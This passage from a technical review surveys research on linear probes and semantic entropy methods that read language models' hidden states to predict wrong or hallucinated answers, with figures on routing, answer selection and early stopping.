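Directions trained on trivia fail on word problems, but probes trained on mathematics do better. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained regularised linear probes on graded answers to mathematics and programming problems in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. The probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B predicted whether the majority of five answers would be correct with an AUROC of 0.845 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A classifier using the problem's words, weighted by rarity, reached 0.761, and one using only the problem's length reached 0.68. On GSM8K the three figures were 0.784, 0.568 and 0.59. These models wrote out their working, unlike those in the trivia study, so the two GSM8K results differ in the task as well as in how the probe was trained.

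In the same work, Lugoloobi and colleagues compared difficulty for people with difficulty for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which have difficulty ratings based on secondary school students' results. They trained one set of probes to predict these ratings and another to predict how often the model would succeed. They then compared predicted and actual values using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, depending on the model, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. The word-based classifier reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate.

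Hidden states therefore predict what students find hard more accurately than what the model will get wrong. Part of this gap may come from measurement. Each success rate for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is based on just five attempts, so many problems tie at five out of five and no probe could rank them. Although weaker, the probe's prediction of success is still more useful for deployment because it identified the model's failures better than the human ratings did.

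Scores are higher on code, but a similar caution applies. On programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, the probes for two small Qwen coding models reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91, while the word-based classifier reached 0.84 and 0.86. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the classifier did slightly better than the probe (0.83 versus 0.81). A task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked, which is a more generous standard than a user who gets only one answer would apply.

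*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses first attempts instead. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, a linear probe on Qwen3-4B's state at the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 divisions of the data. Long task descriptions tend to go with hard tasks, and prompt length alone gave 0.657. To remove this influence, the study fits a straight line that predicts each number in the hidden state from the prompt's length, and keeps only the remainder:

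h′ = h − (a + b × length)

Here a and b each contain one fitted value for every number in the state. If the line predicts 1.2 for a prompt of a certain length and the actual number is 1.5, the probe receives 0.3. After this correction the AUROC was 0.842, so length explains little of the result. The correction doesn't remove any curved relationship with length or other information about the task's wording, such as its topic. Word counts alone predicted success well for the Qwen coding models, so controlling only for length is a weak test.

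In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusion that follows from a list of premises. A classifier using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe that read the model's hidden states before it answered, when they tested both under transfer. A developer who can measure difficulty this way doesn't need hidden states for that task. The researchers add that such a result shows only that this kind of test can't demonstrate what the hidden states contain, not that they contain nothing useful.

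### The effect of longer reasoning

Many models now write out a long chain of working before the final answer, which puts more text between the pre-answer state and the outcome. GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high reasoning settings, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could vary the amount of working without changing the model. The model seems to become harder to predict as it gets more accurate. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%.

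The separate results are less uniform. Each cell gives the probe's AUROC, followed by the model's accuracy:

| Problem set | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 (86.6%) | 0.842 (91.4%) | 0.855 (92.0%) |
| GSM8K | 0.767 (90.0%) | 0.660 (93.3%) | 0.680 (94.4%) |
| AIME | 0.731 (62.0%) | 0.600 (91.3%) | 0.375 (96.3%) |
| AMC (not in the average) | 0.793 (60.3%) | 0.735 (77.8%) | 0.691 (83.7%) |

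The AUROC barely changed on MATH. It dropped most on AIME, a harder competition with only 30 problems in the test set. At 96.3% accuracy, the model would get one or two of them wrong, so the AUROC depends almost entirely on where the probe happens to rank those one or two.

The apparent remedy has the same problem. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the average AUROC at the high setting back to 0.76, but the whole recovery comes from AIME, where the network scored 0.858. It scored 0.823 on MATH and 0.610 on GSM8K, both worse than the linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues take the recovery in the average as a sign that the information survives in a form that a linear probe can't read.

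The AMC results are stronger evidence of a real decline, because they come from 2,975 test problems and fall at each step. The word-based classifier also declined there, from 0.692 to 0.625. The reason may be that extra working fixes errors that were foreseeable from the question but leaves those that arise during the working, which a reading taken before the answer couldn't detect. Results on MATH stayed steady, so the decline isn't inevitable.

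Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B writes longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, including ones it solves reliably. Long reasoning is therefore a worse sign of likely failure than a probe's prediction.

### Choosing a model for each query

If every model in a group has its own probe, a system can compare their chances before any of them writes an answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues send each query to the model with the highest value of

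predicted success − λ × cost

where cost is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much a saving is worth. Take λ = 0.2, a small model with a cost of 0.1 and a large one with a cost of 1. On an easy query with predicted success of 0.80 and 0.95, the small model wins by 0.78 to 0.75. If its predicted success drops to 0.40 on a harder query, the large model wins by 0.75 to 0.38.

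They tested the rule on two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three settings, using a hosting company's prices. Sending all of MATH to the high setting cost $40.00 and gave 92.0% accuracy. The router reached 92.1% for $12.56, a saving of about 70%. But much of that saving was available without a probe, because the medium setting alone gave 91.4% for $11.78. The router also reached 93.1% for $26.18, a higher accuracy than any single model achieved. A perfect predictor would have reached 95.7% for $6.44, so better probes could still raise accuracy and cut costs substantially.

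On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the router matched the high setting's 93.3% accuracy at a cost of $1.13 instead of $1.74. Lugoloobi and colleagues report a saving of 37%, but these prices give about 35%. The router offered no benefit on GSM8K, because the cheaper of the two 7-billion-parameter models already matched the high setting's accuracy at about a fifth of its cost. All these figures come from trying a range of λ values and choosing good ones afterwards, whereas a developer has to fix λ in advance and should expect somewhat worse results.

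### When an early reading is worth having

A score computed before the model answers adds almost nothing to the cost of answering. If the system stops the query because of the score, the only cost is for reading the prompt. In the routing study, GPT-OSS-20B costs $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million tokens written, so answering a 200-token problem with 5,000 tokens of reasoning costs about a hundred times as much as reading it.

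An early warning also lets the system skip a model that is likely to fail, raise the reasoning setting, or search for a document and recompute the score with it in the prompt. The rodeo example suggests that a useful source would raise the second score, but the misleading hints suggest that a bad source could too. Developers can also use the pre-answer activations to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. In a product that shows text as the model writes it, a pre-answer score is the only internal signal available before the user starts reading.

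The case for reading the model before it answers is weaker when answers are short. Writing "Canberra" takes only a token or two, and a probe that waits for them can take account of the answer the model actually chose. A pre-answer score also can't help a system choose the best of several answers to one question. Reading early saves the most when the answer would be long, but on the AMC problems the early reading was also least reliable under those conditions.

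## Reading the model while it answers and afterwards

Unlike a pre-answer probe, a probe on the answer state can use what the model wrote. In a longer reply, the later states also reflect the earlier steps, including any mistakes. This probe requires the model to generate text first, but it can score each token as the model writes it, so the system can stop a long answer partway.

Reading the hidden state later in the answer doesn't always predict correctness better. At the last token of a long reply, the model may be finishing a remark that has little to do with the question, and its hidden state has to help predict whatever comes next. The developer therefore has to choose where in the answer to read.

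### The tokens that state the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared several token positions for reading the models' activations. They had two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B generate free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. A second language model then located the exact answer in each reply. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing that word changes whether the reply is right. They then fitted linear probes at each position, choosing the best layer on validation data.

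The table gives the AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA, Winobias (which asks whom a pronoun refers to) and a set of mathematics questions. The last row replaces the probe with the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities.

| Signal | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Winobias | Llama: maths |
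|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

For Mistral on trivia, reading the activations at the end of the reply predicted correctness less well than reading them right after the prompt, while reading them at the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. For Llama, the same change of position added only 0.02. On nearly all the datasets, the AUROC was high right after the prompt, fell while the model wrote its introductory words, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again more weakly near the end. To read at the peak, a developer has to find the exact answer in every reply, which takes an extra model call unless the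 format makes the answer obvious.

These probes did not work as general error detectors. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, most AUROC values were above 0.5, but they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because the signal was present but reversed. A deployed system would need graded answers from the new task to determine whether to reverse the score. Even with this generous scoring, the transferred probes rarely beat the lowest-logit score, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

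The probes also detected some kinds of error much better than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They trained probes to distinguish each type from the rest, using hidden states from the model's most probable answer. Questions that drew more than ten different answers were easy to recognise, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. Questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time were much harder, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. The probes were therefore better at detecting scattered guessing, which repeated sampling already exposes, than the repeated mistakes that sampling misses.

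### Checking names and dates in long replies

The Connecticut example has only one thing to check, but a page of medical advice may contain dozens of names, doses, dates and citations, some correct and some invented, so a single score for the whole page is of little use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as the model writes it.

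To get labels, Obeso and colleagues asked models for detailed facts about scientific topics, notable people, research literature and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4, using web search, then picked out the entities in each reply, such as names, dates, quantities and references, and labelled each one as supported, not supported, or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. Claude sometimes listed entities that weren't in the reply, so a program removed any whose wording didn't appear there.

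They checked the labels in two ways. A person searched the web for 50 of the entities and agreed with the model on 84%. With so few entities, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. They also inserted 904 factual errors into 100 passages based on Wikipedia and ran the labelling process on the result. It caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. The labelling model marked every altered detail it selected for checking as wrong, so the errors it missed were all details it hadn't selected.

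The false alarms matter more for what the probe learns. The labelling model's instructions were to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to mark them as unverifiable if it could not confirm them. A true but obscure detail could therefore be labelled "hallucinated". A probe that flags obscure details would be scored as correct in such cases, both in training and on a test set labelled the same way. Relabelling 224 replies with Claude Opus 4 changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but a related model following the same instructions may make the same mistakes.

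#### Training on tokens and on whole entities

These probes output the probability that a token belongs to a hallucinated entity, so here a high score is a bad sign. The labels cover whole entities, but often only part of the entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be entirely in the year. If training demanded a high score for every token in the phrase, it would teach the probe to treat "born" and "in" as signs of an error. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two costs:

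loss = (1 − ω) × (sum over tokens of weight × cost) + ω × (sum over entities of the cost of the highest-scoring token)

Each loss is the usual logistic regression loss, −ln(p) for a "hallucinated" label and −ln(1 − p) otherwise. Tokens inside an entity have a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 1, because ordinary words far outnumber entities.

Suppose the probe gives "born", "in" and "2002" scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the entity is hallucinated. Before weighting, the token losses are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, so they penalize the probe heavily for giving low scores to two harmless words. The entity loss depends only on the highest score, 0.9, and is 0.11. If the date is correct, the same 0.9 gives an entity loss of 2.30, so the probe has to give every token in a correct entity a low score. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting weight from the token losses to the entity loss.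 The token losses guide training at the start, before the probe has learned which token matters, and the entity loss then lets it rely on the most informative one.

Obeso and colleagues tried two designs. The linear probe reads one layer near the top of the model and leaves the model unchanged. The adapter probe also trains small sets of extra weights, called low-rank adapters or LoRA, in the layers below. These change the hidden states so that hallucinated entities become easier to separate. As a comparison, they measured semantic entropy by sampling ten continuations from just before each entity and seeing how much their meanings differed. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROCs were:

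| Test text | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical replies | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

In long factual replies, the adapter probe caught 72% of the hallucinated entities, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%, with each method's cut-off set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported entities. In a text with 100 entities, 20 of them false, the adapter probe would flag about 14 of the false ones and 8 of the true ones. If only 5 were false, it would flag 3 or 4 of them and 9 or 10 true ones, so readers would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

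#### Transfer to other text and other models

The training data contained no prompts from HealthBench, the medical set, and no MATH problems. The HealthBench result shows that the probe works on new prompts, but the labels came from the same process as the training labels. MATH is a more independent test because its labels depend only on whether the final answer is right. Each MATH solution received the score of its highest-scoring token, which gives longer solutions more chances to score high, so length may account for part of the result. Token-level uncertainty scored by the same rule reached only 0.69 to 0.78, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. The probe's advantage also depended on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, semantic entropy (0.852) did slightly better than the linear probe (0.845).

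The high TriviaQA results come from a test that is easier than real use, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. Gao and colleagues also excluded questions with mixed results in their neuron study.

On long replies, linear probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUROC below those trained on long text, however much short-answer data they had. Probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 when tested on short answers. Developers therefore need some labelled long text, even though graded trivia is much cheaper to collect, but they may not need to label new text for each model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did almost as well when trained on text written by Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own text, with differences of at most 0.02.

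A probe trained on one model can also check text written by another, if the first model reads that text. Across five models, adapter probes usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their results on their own model's text. An open model could therefore monitor a closed one, though it would have to process the text separately. In this setting, the probe can't be detecting the writing model's uncertainty, because the reading model has no access to the writing model's hidden states. The probe has to rely on the wording and on what the reading model has learned about the subject.

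Asking the model was no substitute for reading its activations. Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether a given sentence from an earlier reply contained a hallucination. The models' answers reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long text. Training the models for this task helped only a little.

#### What the adapters do to the model

The adapters raise the AUROC by changing the model, which can damage its writing. Obeso and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. With unrestricted adapters, a judge model preferred the altered model's replies to the original's only 35.9% of the time, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. The results in the table used mildly restricted adapters, but on this model the judge still preferred the altered model's replies only 34.4% of the time.

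Penalizing changes in the model's next-token probabilities, measured as the KL divergence between the altered and original models, works much better. With a moderate penalty, the judge preferred the altered model 52.8% of the time, and the model scored 71.2% on MMLU. The AUROC on long factual replies was 0.890, compared with 0.894 for the unrestricted adapters and 0.854 for the linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged. A developer can therefore keep most of the gain over the linear probe without an obvious loss of quality.

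#### Stopping the answer when the score is high

Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that acts on the scores. If any token's score went above a cut-off, the system stopped the model and replied that it didn't know. They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using adapters with the KL restriction.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the share of Llama-3.3-70B's attempted answers that were correct rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. The share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. For every 1,000 questions, those percentages work out as follows:

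| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| Probe, cut-off 0.5 | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones, and half of the remaining answers were still wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of right answers too high for practical use. Results for the other four models were similar. For Qwen-2.5-7B, only 11.3% of the remaining answers were correct.

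The method works best when a single detail is wrong, and some errors fall outside this main target. For example, a sentence can falsely say that a real scientist joined a real academy, which leaves no invented name for the probe to find. The labelling model sometimes handled such cases by marking the whole phrase.

### Intermediate answers in a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes something like "wait" or "alternatively", and starts again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used such words to divide the reasoning into passages. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the intermediate answer from each passage and compare it with the correct one. They then trained a probe to predict whether the intermediate answer was correct from the final layer's state at the passage's last token. The probe could be a small neural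 network, but tuning often selected a linear one.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy, was only 0.03 on MATH. The probes' rankings transferred to new problems better than their probabilities did. The probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, but its expected calibration error there was 0.28.

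Some of the signal appears before the model states the intermediate answer. On MATH, a probe predicted whether the upcoming answer would be right with 65% accuracy a tenth of the way through the passage, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. But about 77% of the intermediate answers in this data were right, so always predicting "right" would be about as accurate as the best probe. The AUROC also rose towards the end of the passage, and it is better evidence because always predicting "right" can't inflate it.

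Zhang and colleagues used the scores to stop the reasoning early, at the first intermediate answer that scored above a cut-off. On MATH, the full reasoning gave 88.6% accuracy. A cut-off of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. A cut-off of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and gave 88.2%, which is about two fewer correct answers on roughly 500 test problems. A cut-off of 0.8 gave 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers and using a similar number of tokens.

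That comparison shows that the score contains useful information, but a fixed stopping point is a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues did not test a rule that stops once two intermediate answers in a row agree, which would require no access to hidden states.

Problem difficulty could also explain their AUROC. It pools intermediate answers from all the problems, about seven per problem on MATH, so a probe could do well just by recognising easy problems. Researchers have to compare answers to the same problem to rule this out.

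### Comparing two answers to the same question

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times, getting nine right and one wrong, and a hard question ten times, getting four right and six wrong. A probe that ignores the answers scores every attempt at the easy question 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.4. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts is about 0.77. If each right answer is compared only with wrong answers to the same question, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The within-question test is stricter because the right and wrong answers share the same subject, wording and difficulty, so the probe can't use them to tell the answers apart.

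Kirin applied both tests to Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. It passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, instead of once as an ordinary model would. The looping gives a probe more states to read, but it isn't needed to find a signal, since Kirin could also rank candidate answers by quality with a probe on an ordinary model.

The original version of the experiment used the model's reasoning up to the line that gives the final answer. On GSM8K, solution length and token probabilities together gave an AUROC of 0.731, and adding hidden states raised this to 0.797. However, the experiment did not test prediction before the answer. On a set of logic puzzles, the reasoning had already stated the correct conclusion in 56% of the answers. On GSM8K, the cutoff depended partly on where the correct number appeared, so the input contained a clue to the label.

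Kirin therefore switched to reading only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion. Because every answer is cut to the same length, length can't help the prediction. The task was to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a few facts and rules. On 599 new questions, the hidden states predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence alone.

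Difficulty accounted for much of that gap. For a second set of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin gave the baseline six facts about each question, including how many steps the proof needs and which option is correct. With these facts and token confidence, the baseline reached 0.681, close to the hidden states' 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised it to 0.734. The 95% interval for this gain of 0.053 runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may have added nothing across questions. The baseline had more information than usual, since a deployed system wouldn't have the correct option in advance.

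The within-question test gave a clearer result. Among 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Something in the first 48 tokens therefore distinguishes attempts at a question that will succeed from those that will fail.

Whatever the probe detects is also visible in the text. A simple classifier using the words in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, and DeBERTa, a language model trained on those tokens, did so in 72%. Kirin also found that the wrong answer reached its conclusion first in 185 of 237 pairs from the whole second set. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those 185 pairs but in only 52% of the others, so it may mostly be detecting attempts that are about to conclude too early.

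The result has not yet carried over to other settings. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of 102 pairs on an earlier version of the same model, and both intervals include 50%.

Within-question tests also leave out questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the tests need at least one right and one wrong answer to compare. Even a perfect score would therefore not show how the probe handles consistent mistakes, which matter in deployment.

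### Choosing among several answers

A system that samples several answers and delivers one needs this ability to rank answers to the same question. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces LiLaVe, a probe built for this purpose. It reads the hidden states of a solution's last 16 tokens at five layers, 80 in total. A classifier made of many small decision trees scores each state, and the solution's score is the average.

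LiLaVe had an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MATH problems. Token probabilities reached 0.67, and the model's own 1-to-10 confidence ratings reached 0.79. Two verifiers, each a full 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge solutions, reached 0.79 and 0.90. Their training sets had more than 250,000 examples, compared with about 5,000 for LiLaVe. A small classifier can therefore come close to a judge that needs much more compute, but these AUROCs again pool different questions, so they don't measure how well the classifier chooses between answers to the same question.

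Piotrowski and colleagues tested that choice with two rules. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total. If three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and one reaches 15 with a score of 0.9, best-of-n picks 15, but weighted voting picks 12 because its scores total 1.6.

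A single wrong answer with a very high score can make best-of-n choose incorrectly, and such an answer is more likely to appear as the number of samples grows. If each wrong answer independently has a 2% chance of such a score, the chance of at least one is about 8% among four wrong answers and 28% among sixteen. In the experiments, best-of-n did worse than an ordinary majority vote at higher numbers of samples. Weighted voting did best on all four sets of problems. Its lead was largest on MATH. On two sets of school-level word problems, it was only slightly better than an unweighted vote, and the difference shrank as the number of samples increased.

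The system can also have the model write one solution first, then sample more and vote only if the LiLaVe probe gives that solution a low score. With a limited number of samples, this gave higher accuracy than voting on every question. The developer has to tune the cut-off and the number of extra samples on separate data.

Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among sampled answers, testing whether a model can encode the right answer yet write a wrong one. The probe picked one of 30 answers to each question, and accuracy rose on all three tasks. The gain was 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, including those the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. A majority vote nearly always fails on such questions because the most common answer is wrong, so any other way of choosing has an advantage over it. The probe's success therefore counts as evidence only if it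 also beats a random choice, a comparison that Orgad and colleagues included. They regard the experiment as a diagnosis of the gap between hidden states and output, and do not propose it as a way to reduce errors.

Kirin's results show why probes should be compared with more than random choice. On 39 questions with both correct and incorrect answers among four samples, a probe picked a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A rule based on simple features, such as length and whether the solution had a final-answer line, did so 35 times. Most of these questions had at least one sample with no usable answer, and avoiding such samples was often enough to pick a correct one. After Kirin resampled until all four answers were usable, the probe picked correctly on 27 of 32 questions, the simple rule on 24 and random choice on about 21. With so few questions, the probe's lead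 over the simple rule could be due to chance.

### Asking the model to try again

If a probe flags a solution as doubtful, the system can ask the model to correct it. Piotrowski and colleagues found that asking for corrections to every solution lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the model made many correct solutions wrong. When they asked for corrections only to solutions whose LiLaVe score fell below a cut-off, accuracy rose clearly on two sets of problems and slightly on the others. The best cut-off differed between sets, and the gains at the best cut-offs probably overstate what a developer would get with a cut-off chosen in advance.

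Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, had less success with a more elaborate method. They interrupted Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models during mathematics problems and had them write several questions about their own reasoning. A probe used the hidden states before and after each question to predict how often the model would reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction was 0.6 or less, another copy of the model answered the most promising question, and the original model rewrote the doubtful step. In one version, a separate model that grades reasoning steps also helped decide when to check.

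That version was good at picking out attempts likely to be wrong. Of the 539 attempts it interrupted, 51% had been wrong without any intervention, compared with 21% when Luo and colleagues interrupted nearly every MATH problem. Yet accuracy on the interrupted attempts rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 19 points where all five original answers had agreed on the same wrong result, but fell by 14 where all five had been right. Chance explains part of both changes, because another try can only move accuracy up from 0% or down from 100%. The second copy also had no information that the first lacked, so it could cast doubt on a step but had no outside source for checking whether the doubt was justified.

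## Training on the model's disagreement with itself

The probes described so far learn from graded answers. A developer with many questions but few reliable answers can instead train a probe to predict how much the model's answers to the same question differ. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement, and it can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

### Computing semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one run and incorrectly answer "KRAS G12D" on the next.

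The calculation begins with the model answering the question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness in its choice of tokens for the answers to vary. A program then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. The language model that judges entailment is given the question as well as the answers, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equivalent only as answers to a particular question. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

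Third, the program computes the entropy of the groups' shares:

semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p × ln p)

Here p is the number of answers in a group divided by the total number of answers. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. The shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. The entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it would still be 0.80 if the counts for "Canberra" and "Sydney" were swapped.

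Anyone implementing this should check the divisor, because two papers print a formula that is probably a misprint. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) divides by K, its symbol for the number of groups, and *Shed-Hd* (Vathul, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeats the formula. Farquhar and colleagues divide by the number of answers. In the example, dividing by the number of groups would give shares of 7/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of about −1.34, which is impossible.

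Semantic entropy predicted errors in sentence-length answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, so the grouping accounts for much of the success. A logistic regression trained to predict correctness reached 0.687, but it used only the final layer and had 400 training questions per dataset, so a carefully tuned probe would probably have done better.

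The score also depends on how the program groups answers and on the kind of question. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so reported disagreement where there was none. A yes-or-no question allows only two meanings, so even guessing gives a score of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, which is lower than the score in the Canberra example. "Name a city in France" could get a high score even if every answer is right. The method works best on questions with one short correct answer.

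For a single short answer, the standard method needs ten extra generations and up to 45 comparisons between answers. Longer texts take more work. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes a way to estimate the entropy from fewer answers. Calculating it from the share of answers with each meaning is imprecise when there are few answers, and always gives 0 when there is only one. The new method starts with an estimate of how many different meanings the answers to a question are likely to have, and updates it after each answer. It also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer's wording. If the first answer has a probability of 0.9, all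 the other meanings together can have at most 0.1, so the entropy is probably low. The method stops sampling once the entropy estimate is precise enough. It matched the original method's AUROC with 59% of the samples on average, or about six answers instead of ten.

### Semantic entropy probes

A semantic entropy probe moves the sampling from deployment to training. For each training question, Kossen and colleagues had the model write one answer by taking the most probable token at each step, and stored a hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy of those ten. They used 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. This process needs no answer key, so any suitable list of questions will do.

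They then divided the entropy values into "high" and "low". Their rule picks the cut-off that keeps the values on each side as close as possible to that side's average:

total spread = (sum of squared distances from the low average) + (sum of squared distances from the high average)

If four questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0, a cut between 0.3 and 1.6 gives group averages of 0.15 and 1.8 and a total spread of about 0.13. Moving the cut to either other gap raises the total above 1.4, so the rule labels the first two questions low and the last two high. Splitting the questions into equal halves instead worked almost as well.

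Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the "high" label from the hidden state. Once fitted, it needs only one reading of the hidden state instead of the ten generations and all the comparisons.

The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. The AUROC was slightly lower when the probes read the model's state before the answer than when they read it at the end of the answer. These figures measure how well the probes predict disagreement, not how well they predict errors.

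Kossen and colleagues think the probe probably reached some of its highest AUROC values just by recognising yes-or-no questions, which would reveal little about what the model knows. Such questions tend to have low entropy because so few answers are possible, and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, contains many of them. For Llama-2-7B, the AUROC on BioASQ was very high even in the early layers.

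To check that the probes track uncertainty, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B each TriviaQA question with a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had been mostly around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe was trained only on prompts without passages.

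This result is encouraging, but the probe may have been reacting to the presence of a passage rather than the information in it. Adding irrelevant passages of similar length would help show which. The starting accuracy is also puzzling, because the paper's appendix lists 64.8% for the same model's short answers on TriviaQA. The two figures may come from different prompts.

### Results on familiar and unseen tasks

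Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with correctness probes on four sets of questions, using models from Mistral, Microsoft and Meta that were current in early 2024. They trained both kinds of probe on the same number of examples and scored them on how well they predicted wrong answers.

Although the semantic entropy probes were trained without correct answers, they did about as well as the correctness probes on familiar tasks. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.020 below that of the correctness probes to 0.028 above.

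On unseen tasks, the semantic entropy probes did better with every model:

| Model and answer length | Lead over correctness probes, in AUROC points |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | 10.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 9.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | 7.7 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 7.9 |
| Llama-2-70B, long | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, long | 6.2 |

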